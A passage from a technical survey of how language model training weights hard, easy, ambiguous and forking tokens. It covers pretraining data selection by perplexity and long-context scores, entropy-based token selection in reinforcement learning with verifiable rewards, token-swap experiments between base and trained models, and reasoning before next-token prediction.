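Their example comes from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, in which the character Melquíades returns after being absent for 10,000 tokens. The loss on "Mel", the first part of his name, is 4.84 with the short context and 3.76 with the long one, so its score is 1.08. The word "one" in the same sentence has losses of 4.40 and 4.54, so it is about as hard to predict as the name, but its score is only 0.14 because the earlier text doesn't help.

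The short-context prediction came either from a frozen copy of the original model or from the model in training, given a shortened context. The researchers either kept only the highest-scoring tokens or kept all tokens and weighted them using a mix of score-based weights and equal weights.

| Tokens that count | Source of the short-context prediction | MMLU | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
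| All, equally | None | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |
| Top 20% | Model in training | 60.2 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| All, weighted | Model in training | 62.9 | 45.1 | 90.1 |
| Top 40% | Frozen original | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| All, weighted | Frozen original | 63.1 | 43.9 | 90.3 |

Training on the top 20% gave the best long-context results but lowered MMLU, a test with short prompts, by 3.2 points. MMLU fell because the short and long contexts are identical for the first 8,000 tokens of each passage, so those tokens all score zero and the model never trains on predicting them. The frozen model gives these tokens useful scores, which eliminates the drop in MMLU. However, the frozen scorer worked poorly for Phi-2, a smaller model whose context the researchers extended sixteenfold.

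Selection can also become too narrow. When the top 40% included only tokens that the long context made easier to predict, RULER fell to 85.3 and MMLU to 59.3, both worse than with equal weights. Helm and colleagues then required a larger benefit from distant text, which left most tokens with a score of zero, and filled the rest of the 40% at random. The scores recovered to 90.3 and 62.7. This change removed tokens that depended only weakly on distant text and added random ones, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the random tokens. But it suggests that even a model learning to use distant text needs training on other tokens.

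### What the easy tokens contribute

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction*, tested directly whether a model can learn from its hard tokens alone. They began with the last layer of the network, which stores a vector θ_v for each token v in the vocabulary. The model gives v a high probability when this vector matches φ(x), its internal representation of the preceding text x. If training has fully converged with a penalty of strength λ on large parameters, each of these vectors is a weighted sum over the N training samples:

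$$\theta_v = \frac{1}{2N\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{1}[y_i=v]-q(v\mid x_i)\big)\,\varphi(x_i)$$

A sample is a preceding text x_i with its next token y_i. The bracket is the remaining error in the probability of v, so samples the model still gets wrong contribute most. Li and colleagues call a sample a support sample if this error is at least 0.9 in size for some v. Some support samples pull the model towards the right token, and others push it away from a wrong token that it predicts with confidence. In both cases the model gives the right token a probability of at most 10%, so a support sample is any sample with a loss of at least 2.3 nats.

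For a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 2.37 million samples from Wikipedia, 54% of the samples were support samples. These included 86% of verbs but only 20% of punctuation marks. The researchers then removed samples in different ways and trained new models on the rest.

| Samples removed | Test loss, whole model trained | Test loss, only last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 5.08 |
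| All easy samples | 6.57 | 5.64 |
| Mostly easy samples, chosen by probability | 5.69 | 5.13 |
| The same number at random | 5.47 | 5.18 |

Removing easy tokens did much more damage than removing tokens at random, the opposite of what we would expect if the model learned little from easy tokens. The model trained only on hard samples did worse even on those samples, with a loss of 6.43, compared with 6.17 for the model trained on a random selection that included only about half of them. The pattern was the same for a model with 774 million parameters, which had a test loss of 6.67 when trained on hard samples and 5.51 when trained on a random selection.

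Selection bias probably causes part of the damage. Suppose writers continue "The food was" with "delicious" 95% of the time and "bland" 5%. A good model gives "delicious" a high probability and "bland" a low one, so a training set of hard samples contains only "bland", and a new model trained on it learns to always predict "bland". Consistent with this explanation, the model trained only on hard samples gave the right token a probability of 10% or less on 2.36 million of the 2.37 million original samples. Ranking by entropy avoids this bias because entropy doesn't depend on which token actually came next.

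Li and colleagues conclude that easy samples also help the earlier layers learn representations. Favouring hard samples worked slightly better than removing samples at random when they kept those layers fixed and trained only the last one, but worse when they trained the whole model. A token that is easy for the finished model may therefore have been essential earlier in training, when the model was still learning grammar and common phrases.

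These experiments used very little text, and the share of hard samples fell when the researchers added more text. A better-trained model could probably skip more of the easy tokens, as the *ESLM* results suggest. The findings still rule out the simple claim that a model learns only from the hard tokens in its training text.

### Choosing whole documents by difficulty

Developers can also select whole passages by perplexity. This keeps the text intact, but the single score combines easy tokens, useful hard tokens and noise.

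In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) used models with up to 52 billion parameters to rank 2,048-token passages by how hard they were to predict. The passages came from a 7.6-billion-token sample of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, from which they had already removed much of the worst text. They then trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on passages from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking. The easiest passages made poor training data, and those from the middle worked best.

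Keeping only the middle half of passages, ranked by their perplexity under the largest scoring model, lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with no pruning, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. These gains are small, since 1% in perplexity is about 0.01 nats. But the model given the middle 30% was trained on each passage about 15 times, and it still did slightly better than the model given the full set, which was trained on each passage about four times. Perplexity was also a better pruning measure than two more elaborate ones, one based on prediction errors early in training and the other on how much text a model had memorised.

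*Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024) reports larger gains for a model with 125 million parameters, trained on about 3 billion tokens of filtered web text. After 40% of the data was pruned by perplexity, the model's perplexity on a separate corpus was 84.2, compared with 90.2 without pruning and 93.7 after pruning 40% at random. However, pruning only 30% at random gave a worse result, 99.9, so chance differences between runs may be several points.

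Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, asked whether a small model could choose the training text for a much larger one. In the conference version, Ankner et al. (2025) report that pruning the data this way raised a 3-billion-parameter model's benchmark scores by up to 2.04 points and let it match ordinary training in up to 1.45 times fewer steps. Pruning also helped when data was scarce and when the model trained for unusually long. The Decoder reports that the small model had 125 million parameters and that different kinds of training data needed different approaches.

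The best perplexity band to train on varies between corpora because perplexity doesn't show how much of a passage's loss is avoidable. For example, the hardest passages in two hypothetical corpora might both have a loss of 3.5 nats per token. In a collection of textbooks, these passages might be dense technical prose, with 0.8 nats of avoidable loss per token. In a raw web crawl, they might be broken tables, with only 0.1. If middling passages have 0.4 nats of avoidable loss per token in both corpora, training works best on the hardest textbook passages but on the middling crawl passages.

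Code often has a lower loss per token than prose because much of it follows fixed patterns, so a single loss cut-off for a mixed corpus could discard code as too easy. The range of difficulty that is useful for training also changes as a model learns, which is why the experiments in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* favoured passages the model was about to learn.

For fine-tuning, the newer *PPL-Factory* (2026) similarly adapts the choice to the task and to the amount of data a developer can train on. It reports better results than a fixed perplexity rule on language modelling and mathematical reasoning, and better results than several methods that need more computation, including gradient-based ones.

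### Separating noise and ambiguity from what a model can learn

So far, "noise" has meant both errors in the text and ambiguous contexts, which have many possible continuations. A model gains nothing useful from learning errors, but it should learn which continuations are possible in an ambiguous context and how likely each one is. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that ambiguous contexts are also harder to learn. The paper measures the model's own error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the result doesn't simply reflect higher irreducible loss.

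Their theory considers contexts in which k tokens are equally likely and every other token is impossible. It covers the last layer of the network, which turns an internal vector of h numbers into probabilities for a vocabulary of d tokens. Ambiguity makes learning harder in four ways:

- **Capacity.** The layer has to associate each context with k tokens instead of one. The number of contexts it can store is proportional to hd/k.
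- **Vector size.** To represent every possible set of k tokens exactly, the layer needs h to be at least 2k, even if the rest of the network is ideal.
- **Training time.** Each possible token appears in only one of every k examples. Early on, the error falls at a rate of 1/k, and after a long training time t it is still about k(d − k)/(td).
- **Sampling noise.** Training on one continuation at a time, instead of the full distribution, leaves an extra error of (k − 1)/(4k) in the study's units.

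| Equally likely tokens | Irreducible loss | Contexts the layer can store, relative to one certain token | Error late in training, relative to one certain token | Extra error from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1/10 | about 10 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1/100 | about 100 | 0.248 |

Zucchet and colleagues tested the theory on a 4-million-parameter model and artificial text in which the probabilities of the next word depended only on the previous two. The model had larger errors on more ambiguous contexts than on equally common but less ambiguous ones, and it gave too much probability to words that could not follow. Using larger internal vectors and training on the exact probabilities instead of single continuations both helped mainly with ambiguous contexts. More training steps helped with all contexts about equally. The slow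 early phase did not appear, perhaps because even the shortest run had passed it.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, so the researchers used a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model as a stand-in and measured how far the 1-billion-parameter version's predictions were from its predictions. Errors were again larger in ambiguous contexts. There were exceptions, such as rare contexts that both models predicted well by copying from earlier text. The larger model is imperfect, so this comparison is less certain than the artificial one.

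The finding partly answers the noise objection. A high-entropy context can have both a lot of irreducible loss and a lot of avoidable error, so extra weight on it is not necessarily wasted. But each example in such a context gives a noisier training signal, and learning more precisely how often writers choose "couch" over "floor" may not improve reasoning. The methods above differ in how well they separate avoidable error from irreducible loss.

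| Method | What it compares | Effect on noise and ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| *ESLM*, loss version | A token's loss with others in the batch | Keeps misprints, random digits and ambiguous tokens |
| *ESLM*, entropy version, and Su and colleagues | How uncertain the predictions are | Gives little weight to a misprint after a confident prediction, but favours ambiguous contexts |
| Helm and colleagues | Loss with short and long context | Gives little weight to tokens that are equally hard with both |
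| Rho-1 | Loss of the current model and a reference model | Drops tokens the reference model can't predict either |
| Marion and colleagues | Average loss of whole passages | Drops the hardest passages, but keeps noise within the others |
| *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* | When tokens' losses fall | Favours text whose loss should fall soon |

Methods that compare two losses are best at separating learnable from unlearnable tokens, but only for the purpose the second loss represents, such as using distant text or imitating a curated collection. Su and colleagues use only one model's entropy, and they acknowledge that too many noisy samples could make their method harmful.

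Changing the weight of a token's own loss cannot remove the harm the token does as context. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* tested an ideal case, in which the researchers inserted wrong tokens at known positions. When the wrong tokens were plausible substitutes, excluding them from the loss did not reduce the damage, because the model still learned to predict the following text from them. Marking the same positions as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of the damage.

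Methods for later training treat high-entropy tokens in opposite ways. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) removes them from the ordinary loss during fine-tuning on small datasets, on the grounds that they dominate the gradient and pull the model away from what it learned in pretraining. *LoopRPT* (2026), a method for models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, applies losses borrowed from reinforcement learning only to the tokens with the highest entropy. These rules can both be reasonable, because imitating one writer's arbitrary choice can be harmful when there are few examples, while a reward can reinforce whichever choice works.

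*Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The method trains them on easy tokens when most of the text is hidden and on hard ones when more of it is visible. A token that is impossible to infer from little context can be useful for training when the model sees more of the text.

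### Larger models, training from scratch and the cost of scoring

The largest gains came from further training a finished model towards a known goal, as in Rho-1's mathematics experiments, and gains in training from scratch were smaller. Helm and colleagues state that their method does not suit the early phases of training from scratch, because it needs a good language model to score the tokens. *ESLM* and Su and colleagues avoid this requirement by scoring with the model being trained, but they lose the comparison that helps to exclude noise.

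None of these experiments shows what would happen at the scale of current leading models. The saving in *ESLM* barely changed between 124 and 774 million parameters. Marion and colleagues improved perplexity by 1.5% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they trained it on only 7.6 billion tokens, about five per parameter. Larger models trained on more text might gain less, since the ordinary gradient already gives little weight to tokens they predict well, or they might gain more if a larger share of their remaining loss is noise. The 200-billion-token run by Su and colleagues is the best evidence that a benefit can last through longer training, but it covers only one model size.

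Scoring tokens can take more time than it saves. On a fixed budget of computation, the 124-million-parameter *ESLM* model took 13.5 hours to train, compared with 9.3 for ordinary training. Even with the 5.85% saving, it would have needed about 36% more time to reach the same loss. The researchers blame hardware that handles irregular selections of tokens badly. Helm and colleagues give a more basic reason to doubt the saving. In a standard transformer, leaving tokens out of the loss doesn't speed up the gradient computation, because a dropped token still serves as context for later ones, whose gradients pass back through it. Rho-1 took 24.5 hours in the same comparison because it also had to run a reference model. *ssToken* (2025), which presents a selection method for fine-tuning, also calls for more practical alternatives to separately trained reference models.

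The computation needed to select documents depends mainly on the size of the model that scores them. By the same estimate of two operations per parameter to make a prediction and six to train, scoring 7.6 billion tokens with the 52-billion-parameter model used by Marion and colleagues takes about 32 times as much computation as training one of their small models. Using such a large scorer makes sense only if many models, or much larger ones, train on the selected text. A scorer with 125 million parameters needs far less computation. If it reads two tokens for every one that a 3-billion-parameter model trains on, scoring adds about 3% to the computation for training, not counting what it takes to train the scorer. In their best result, Ankner et al. reduced training steps by about 31%, which would save much more computation than the scoring adds.

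## Whether a few tokens decide the outcome of written reasoning

In pretraining, a model learns from tokens that people wrote. When it works through a problem step by step, it writes its own tokens, and one wrong step can make the rest of the reasoning wrong. Researchers test whether a few tokens decide the answer by changing tokens while a model writes, or by training it on only some of the tokens it has written.

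Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage of training that uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem. Training then makes the tokens of right solutions more probable and those of wrong solutions less probable. GRPO, the most common algorithm, compares the reward r_i of each solution with the rewards of its whole group:

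$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 solutions are right. Each right solution has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a solution is assigned that solution's advantage. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that in a 3,000-token derivation, "Let" and "=" therefore get as much credit as the decisive step.

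### How a forking token differs from a hard token

A hard token in pretraining has a single right answer, which is the token that actually comes next in the text. A forking token is one where the model's own predictions have high entropy, and several continuations may be right. For example, a proof can often proceed by either induction or contradiction.

High entropy doesn't guarantee that the choice matters. Let q_j be the probability that the model writes token j next, and V_j the chance that its solution ends in the right answer if it does. Let V̄ be the average of these chances, weighted by q_j. The average push that reinforcement learning gives to the score of token j is then proportional to

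$$q_j\,(V_j - \bar V)$$

Three invented choices show what this implies.

| Choice of next token | Probability of each | Chance of a right answer after each | Entropy | Push towards the better token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" or "thus" | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.69 | 0 |
| "multiply" or "add" | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.063 |
| "multiply" or "add", with "add" almost certain | 0.001 and 0.999 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.0007 |

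The two synonyms have the highest entropy, but the outcome doesn't depend on which one the model writes. When "add" is almost certain, the choice between "add" and "multiply" matters as much as before, but the model writes "multiply" so rarely that reinforcement learning has almost no chance to reward it. Pretraining doesn't have this limit. If a human text continued with "multiply", the push on its score would be 0.999.

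Reinforcement learning thus acts mainly where the model already gives several possible next tokens substantial probability. If its effects are concentrated on these high-entropy tokens, that is partly because of how the method works, and whether the answer is correct may still depend on other tokens.

### The 80/20 study

The best-known evidence for forking tokens comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Alibaba and Tsinghua University that is separate from the Wang group at Xiaohongshu. The team had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, write more than a million tokens of solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672 nats.

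Among tokens that occurred more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy often connected steps of the argument, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or introduced an assumption, such as "suppose" and "define". Those with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Making the model's choices less random at tokens with entropy above 0.672 lowered its AIME scores far more than doing so at the other tokens.

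Wang and colleagues then trained each of three base models twice with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, once using every token and once using only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Tokens that count | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six mathematics tests | Average length of a solution, in tokens |
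|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | All | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| 8 billion parameters | Top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |
| 14 billion parameters | All | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| 14 billion parameters | Top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| 32 billion parameters | All | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| 32 billion parameters | Top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |

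The gain grew with model size. The largest model's 7.7 extra points on AIME 2024 amount to about 2.3 more problems out of 30. Solutions also became 24% longer for that model and 61% longer for the 14-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning rather than from better choices at forks. The gain also appeared on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, although the training problems were mostly mathematical.

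When only the other 80% of tokens, those with low entropy, counted, the 8-billion-parameter model did much worse than with ordinary training. This shows that low-entropy tokens contribute little to reinforcement learning, as the formula above predicts, because a model that almost always writes the same token can't compare it with alternatives. Wang and colleagues conclude that these tokens contribute little to reasoning, but the result doesn't show that, because a wrong digit in a low-entropy position still makes a solution wrong.

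The exact share of tokens mattered less. The smallest model scored about the same when trained on the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens by entropy. The larger two did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. Wang and colleagues think that training on the top 20% keeps the model exploring different solutions, since its overall entropy stayed highest in that version. Reinforcement learning barely changed which positions had high entropy. After 1,360 training steps, 86.7% of the positions in the top 20% had also been in the base model's top 20%.

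The researchers' one test outside the Qwen family used Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only about 1% of the training problems, so they first had to train it on 10,000 solutions from a Qwen model. Training on forking tokens did better here too, but both versions scored so low that the researchers call the result less convincing.

### Controls with other subsets of tokens

That a fifth of the tokens can replace all of them is less surprising than it sounds. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, trained on a *random* half of the tokens. They weighted each token's contribution by the inverse of its chance of selection p:

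$$\hat L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{m_t}{p}\,L_t$$

L_t is the training objective at token t, and m_t is 1 if the token is selected and 0 if not. With p at one half, each selected token counts double, so the average update is the same as for the full text and only the noise increases. Training on this random half matched ordinary GRPO on mathematics tests. One of the models was Qwen3-8B, the size at which Wang and colleagues also found almost no difference between training on forking tokens and training on all tokens. So equal scores at that size are no evidence that forking tokens are special. Random selection doesn't explain the gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters or the failure of training on the low-entropy 80%.

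*Beyond Entropy* (2026) ranked tokens by how far the model's prediction at each one departed from the average prediction in its group, and found that training on either the most distinctive 10% or the other 90% beat training on all of them. On the school math problems of GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5% after ordinary GRPO, which uses all tokens, 66.2% with only the top 10%, and 60.6% with only the other 90%. Given four attempts at each problem, the two subsets scored 85.3% and 85.1%, against 78.5% for all tokens. If leaving out either part helps, some of the benefit may come from changing the size or noise of the updates rather than from finding the decisive tokens.

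Selecting tokens by entropy can also fail outside reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents a method for training a model on given solutions. The model scored 27.0 on AIME 2024 when trained on all tokens and 24.2 when trained only on those above the same 0.672 entropy cut-off. On AIME 2025, the score fell from 28.8 to 25.1. One possible reason is that the cut-off discards tokens where the model is confident but wrong. Imitation can correct these mistakes because the given solution contains the right token, which the model seldom samples in reinforcement learning.

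### Do low-probability tokens help or harm?

Many of the tokens a model writes at high-entropy positions have low probability, and these can disrupt training. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that low-probability tokens dominate the updates because, as in pretraining, a token's contribution grows with 1 − q, where q is its probability. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Updating only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of likely tokens more than updating on the likely tokens themselves. Among tokens from correct solutions with a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more probable after an ordinary update, although all of them should have.

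Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. One gives less weight to unlikely tokens by multiplying each token's advantage by αq + (1 − α), with α between 0 and 1. The other updates on unlikely tokens first, then on likely ones. Together, the remedies improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance on the puzzles by 46.2% over ordinary GRPO. Giving less weight to unlikely tokens seems to contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, who improved performance by discarding tokens, most of which were likely.

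A possible explanation lies in how often training reuses each batch of solutions. GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move. It computes the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to its old one, and the token stops counting once ρ has left a fixed window in the direction that training favours. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives an approximation for the spread of this ratio:

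$$\operatorname{Var}(\rho) \approx \kappa^2 (1-q)^2$$

where κ reflects the size of the update. If κ is 0.3, a token with a probability of 0.95 has a ratio within about 0.015 of 1, while one with a probability of 0.1 typically strays by 0.27. DAPO's window runs from 0.8 to 1.28, so it removes many unlikely tokens and hardly any likely ones. Yang and colleagues updated twice on each batch, before the window had removed much, and the unlikely tokens dominated. Wang and colleagues updated 16 times, by which point many of the most unstable tokens no longer counted.

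Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, ran both methods under the same conditions, with eight updates per batch. They also tested a measure of their own, which compares how surprising the chosen token was with how surprising the model's choices are on average at that point:

$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\ln q(x_t)}{H_t}$$

where H_t is the entropy. An RSI near 1 means that the model wrote a token it was almost sure of, and a very negative one means that it wrote something far less likely than usual. Their method drops tokens at both extremes. The scores are averages over AIME and AMC, an easier competition.

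| Tokens that count | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.15 | 18.53 | 29.05 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 11.64 | 17.86 | 29.88 |
| Method of Yang and colleagues | 11.83 | 18.32 | 28.87 |
| Moderate RSI | 14.25 | 21.83 | 31.24 |

Neither earlier method helped much, even though these models also belong to the Qwen family. The rerun doesn't refute the result Wang and colleagues reported at 32 billion parameters, because it limited solutions to 4,096 tokens, compared with 20,480 in their study, and they also found little gain in small models. RSI's advantage is also fragile. Lv and colleagues used a different upper limit for each model size, and with a common limit of 0.9 the gains over GRPO were 0.54, 3.30 and 0.08 points. They also fixed the random seed, so the table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

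*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written without the least likely tokens, those making up the last 5% of the model's probability, lowered its scores substantially. Stricter filters lowered them further. This is probably because a model must write an unusual token at least occasionally to learn that it leads to right answers.

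### What high entropy picks out

Entropy is an imperfect guide to the points where reasoning can change course, because it can be high even when the model clearly favours one token. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly over 300 others, the entropy is 2.3 nats. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69 nats. For this reason, *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses the gap between the two most likely tokens instead.

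Even when two tokens are almost equally likely, they may be different wordings of the same thing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", and proposes continuing the solution several times from each alternative and comparing the results. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified tokens used to plan the next stage of a solution. Most of them had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used this way.

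Researchers also disagree about which tokens are forks. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), "Wait", "But" and "Perhaps" were common among the least probable 1% of tokens, while the 1% with the highest entropy were mostly line breaks and mathematical terms such as "sqrt". *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) identified forks by a measure of the model's confidence, and these were mainly variables, digits and operators. In its sample, 83% of forks came in the middle of a key step or just after one. The list of connecting words in the 80/20 study may depend on its method, which averaged entropy over all uses of a word and left out rare words.

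Similar doubts apply to using entropy to shorten written reasoning. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites a finding that selecting tokens by entropy is no better than random selection after researchers correct for formatting and numbers.

### Swapping tokens between two models

A direct way to find the decisive tokens is to compare a base model's choices with those of the same model after reinforcement learning, and to swap them. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to four pairs of Qwen models on 500 MATH problems. The two models in a pair preferred different tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions. At these positions, the base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times higher than elsewhere, and the trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely tokens.

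When the researchers replaced the base model's token with the trained model's at every disagreement, the base model's accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. The procedure all but guarantees this result, because both models always wrote their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's solution. Two other findings are more informative. Random alternatives brought no gain, and most of the places to intervene could be found from entropy alone. Using the trained model's choice wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats matched the trained model's accuracy in one pair of models, came close in another, and improved accuracy substantially in the other two.

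Akgül and colleagues then trained a model at high-entropy positions without reinforcement learning. Their method takes a few hundred of the base model's own solutions, favours the choices at those positions that led to right answers, and holds the predictions at all other tokens in place. It matched or exceeded models trained with full reinforcement learning on mathematics tests, using tens of problems and minutes of training on one processor. This is stronger evidence that forks matter than the exact match is, because here the trained model didn't supply the answers.

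*Sparse but Critical* (2026) swapped tokens in both directions between Qwen2.5-32B and each of two versions that others had trained with reinforcement learning, SimpleRL and the stronger DAPO model. It swapped tokens only where the two models' predictions differed by more than a set amount. The models sampled their tokens instead of always using the most likely one. The results are for AIME 2024.

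| Swap | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base model's solutions | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| Base model's tokens into SimpleRL solutions | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base model's solutions | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| Base model's tokens into DAPO solutions | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

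A small share of tokens thus accounts for the whole difference between the models. In the DAPO case, however, that share is still 280 tokens in one solution. The researchers also capped the number of swaps and let the original model finish alone. Accuracy changed steadily as the cap rose, so the effect builds up over many choices. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

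Not all of these decisive tokens are high-entropy forks. SimpleRL mostly changed predictions where the base model was uncertain, but DAPO also changed many confident ones. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compared several ways of choosing which tokens to swap. The best method used the trained model's log-probability for a token minus the base model's, the same kind of subtraction that Rho-1 uses to find learnable tokens in human text. With this method, replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to match the trained model. Selecting by entropy took clearly more replacements but still did much better than chance.

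Swaps like these show where reinforcement learning made a difference, but a right answer also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The base model had already learned there to rank nearly all the better tokens among its top choices. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also found that most of the change in probability occurs at high-entropy tokens, but it calls this a correlation and cautions that much longer reinforcement learning might do more than sharpen existing abilities.

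### Breaking and repairing single solutions

Other researchers look for single tokens that make a particular solution fail or succeed, often called critical tokens. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) compares a model trained on correct solutions with one trained on incorrect solutions, and finds words such as "owed" that tend to lead to a wrong result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a stricter test, which replaces one token in a correct solution with each reasonable alternative in turn and has the model complete the rest. The original token is critical if every alternative leads to a wrong answer. By this definition, a token can be critical even if the model gave it a probability close to 1.

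A token that decides whether a solution is right can look trivial. In *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began a solution with "There are 4 friends", followed by a comma, and then left the host of the birthday party out of its count. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and got the right answer. The paper presents three such cases as illustrations and doesn't measure how common they are.

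*EP-GRPO* (2026) used a larger sample and randomly replaced 5% of the tokens in each solution. Accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as much when these were the highest-entropy tokens as when they were the lowest-entropy ones. In *Finding the Cracks* (2026), replacing tokens its method identified as critical improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random ones.

Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, define hard tokens by what happens inside the model. They mainly studied Huginn-0125, which passes its internal state through the same layers 32 times before it writes each token. For the token it finally writes, let m_i be its lead over the nearest rival after pass i, measured in the scores that the model turns into probabilities. The token is hard if the model was once much surer of it than at the end:

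$$\max_i m_i - m_{32} > 1.5$$

Such tokens made up about 10% to 15% of the output. Many were numbers, operators and punctuation, and they usually had high entropy.

Yu and colleagues took solutions that the model had got right and replaced up to five tokens in each, drawing at random from the three most likely candidates. On GSM8K, replacing hard tokens made 52.9% of the solutions wrong, compared with 31.3% for easy tokens. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the figures were 71.9% and 25.9%. The rest of each text stayed fixed, so a replacement could change the score only by altering the final answer or the words that mark it. Because the later reasoning could not change in response, the experiment doesn't show that hard tokens determine its direction.

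Another test did let the model continue. At 2% to 3% of positions, the token it finally chose was not in the lead for all of the last 16 passes. Replacing these tokens with their main rivals made 23.9% of correct solutions wrong and corrected 9.9% of wrong ones. There is no comparable figure for other tokens, so the test doesn't show how unusual these positions are.

LoopCD is a way to correct hard tokens by subtracting part of an early pass's log-probabilities from those of the last pass, which penalises tokens that the model favoured too soon. This raised Huginn's GSM8K score from 33.2% to 36.4%. Correcting only the hard tokens, 10.7% of the total, gave 35.7%, and correcting only the easy ones gave 34.7%. Correcting a hard token therefore had far more effect on average than correcting an easy one, but the two partial versions' scores differ by only 14 problems out of 1,319, and correcting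 the easy tokens also helped.

### Reasoning before the hard tokens of ordinary text

Written reasoning that helps a model answer questions might also help it predict the hard tokens in human text. Quiet-STaR, a 2024 method by Zelikman and colleagues, trained a model to write short hidden thoughts as it read web text, and rewarded thoughts that made the text after them easier to predict. Prediction improved most on tokens that had been hard to predict. The model was not trained on the test tasks, but its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions.

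In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes a chain of thought before predicting each next token, and earns a reward only if the prediction matches the text. It makes several attempts at each token, and each attempt is compared with the group average. If all are right or all are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing, so training favours tokens of middling difficulty. Noise is still a problem, because when the next token is a random digit, about one attempt in ten is right by luck, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

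*RLP* (2025) avoids most of this by rewarding a thought c for how much it lowers the loss on the next token:

$$R = \ln q(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \ln \bar q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without a thought. As with excess loss, the subtraction cancels the irreducible loss on average, so thoughts about a random digit receive no net reward. Thoughts about easy tokens receive little, because the model already predicts those tokens well. RLP therefore mainly rewards thoughts about hard but learnable tokens, without selecting those tokens in advance.

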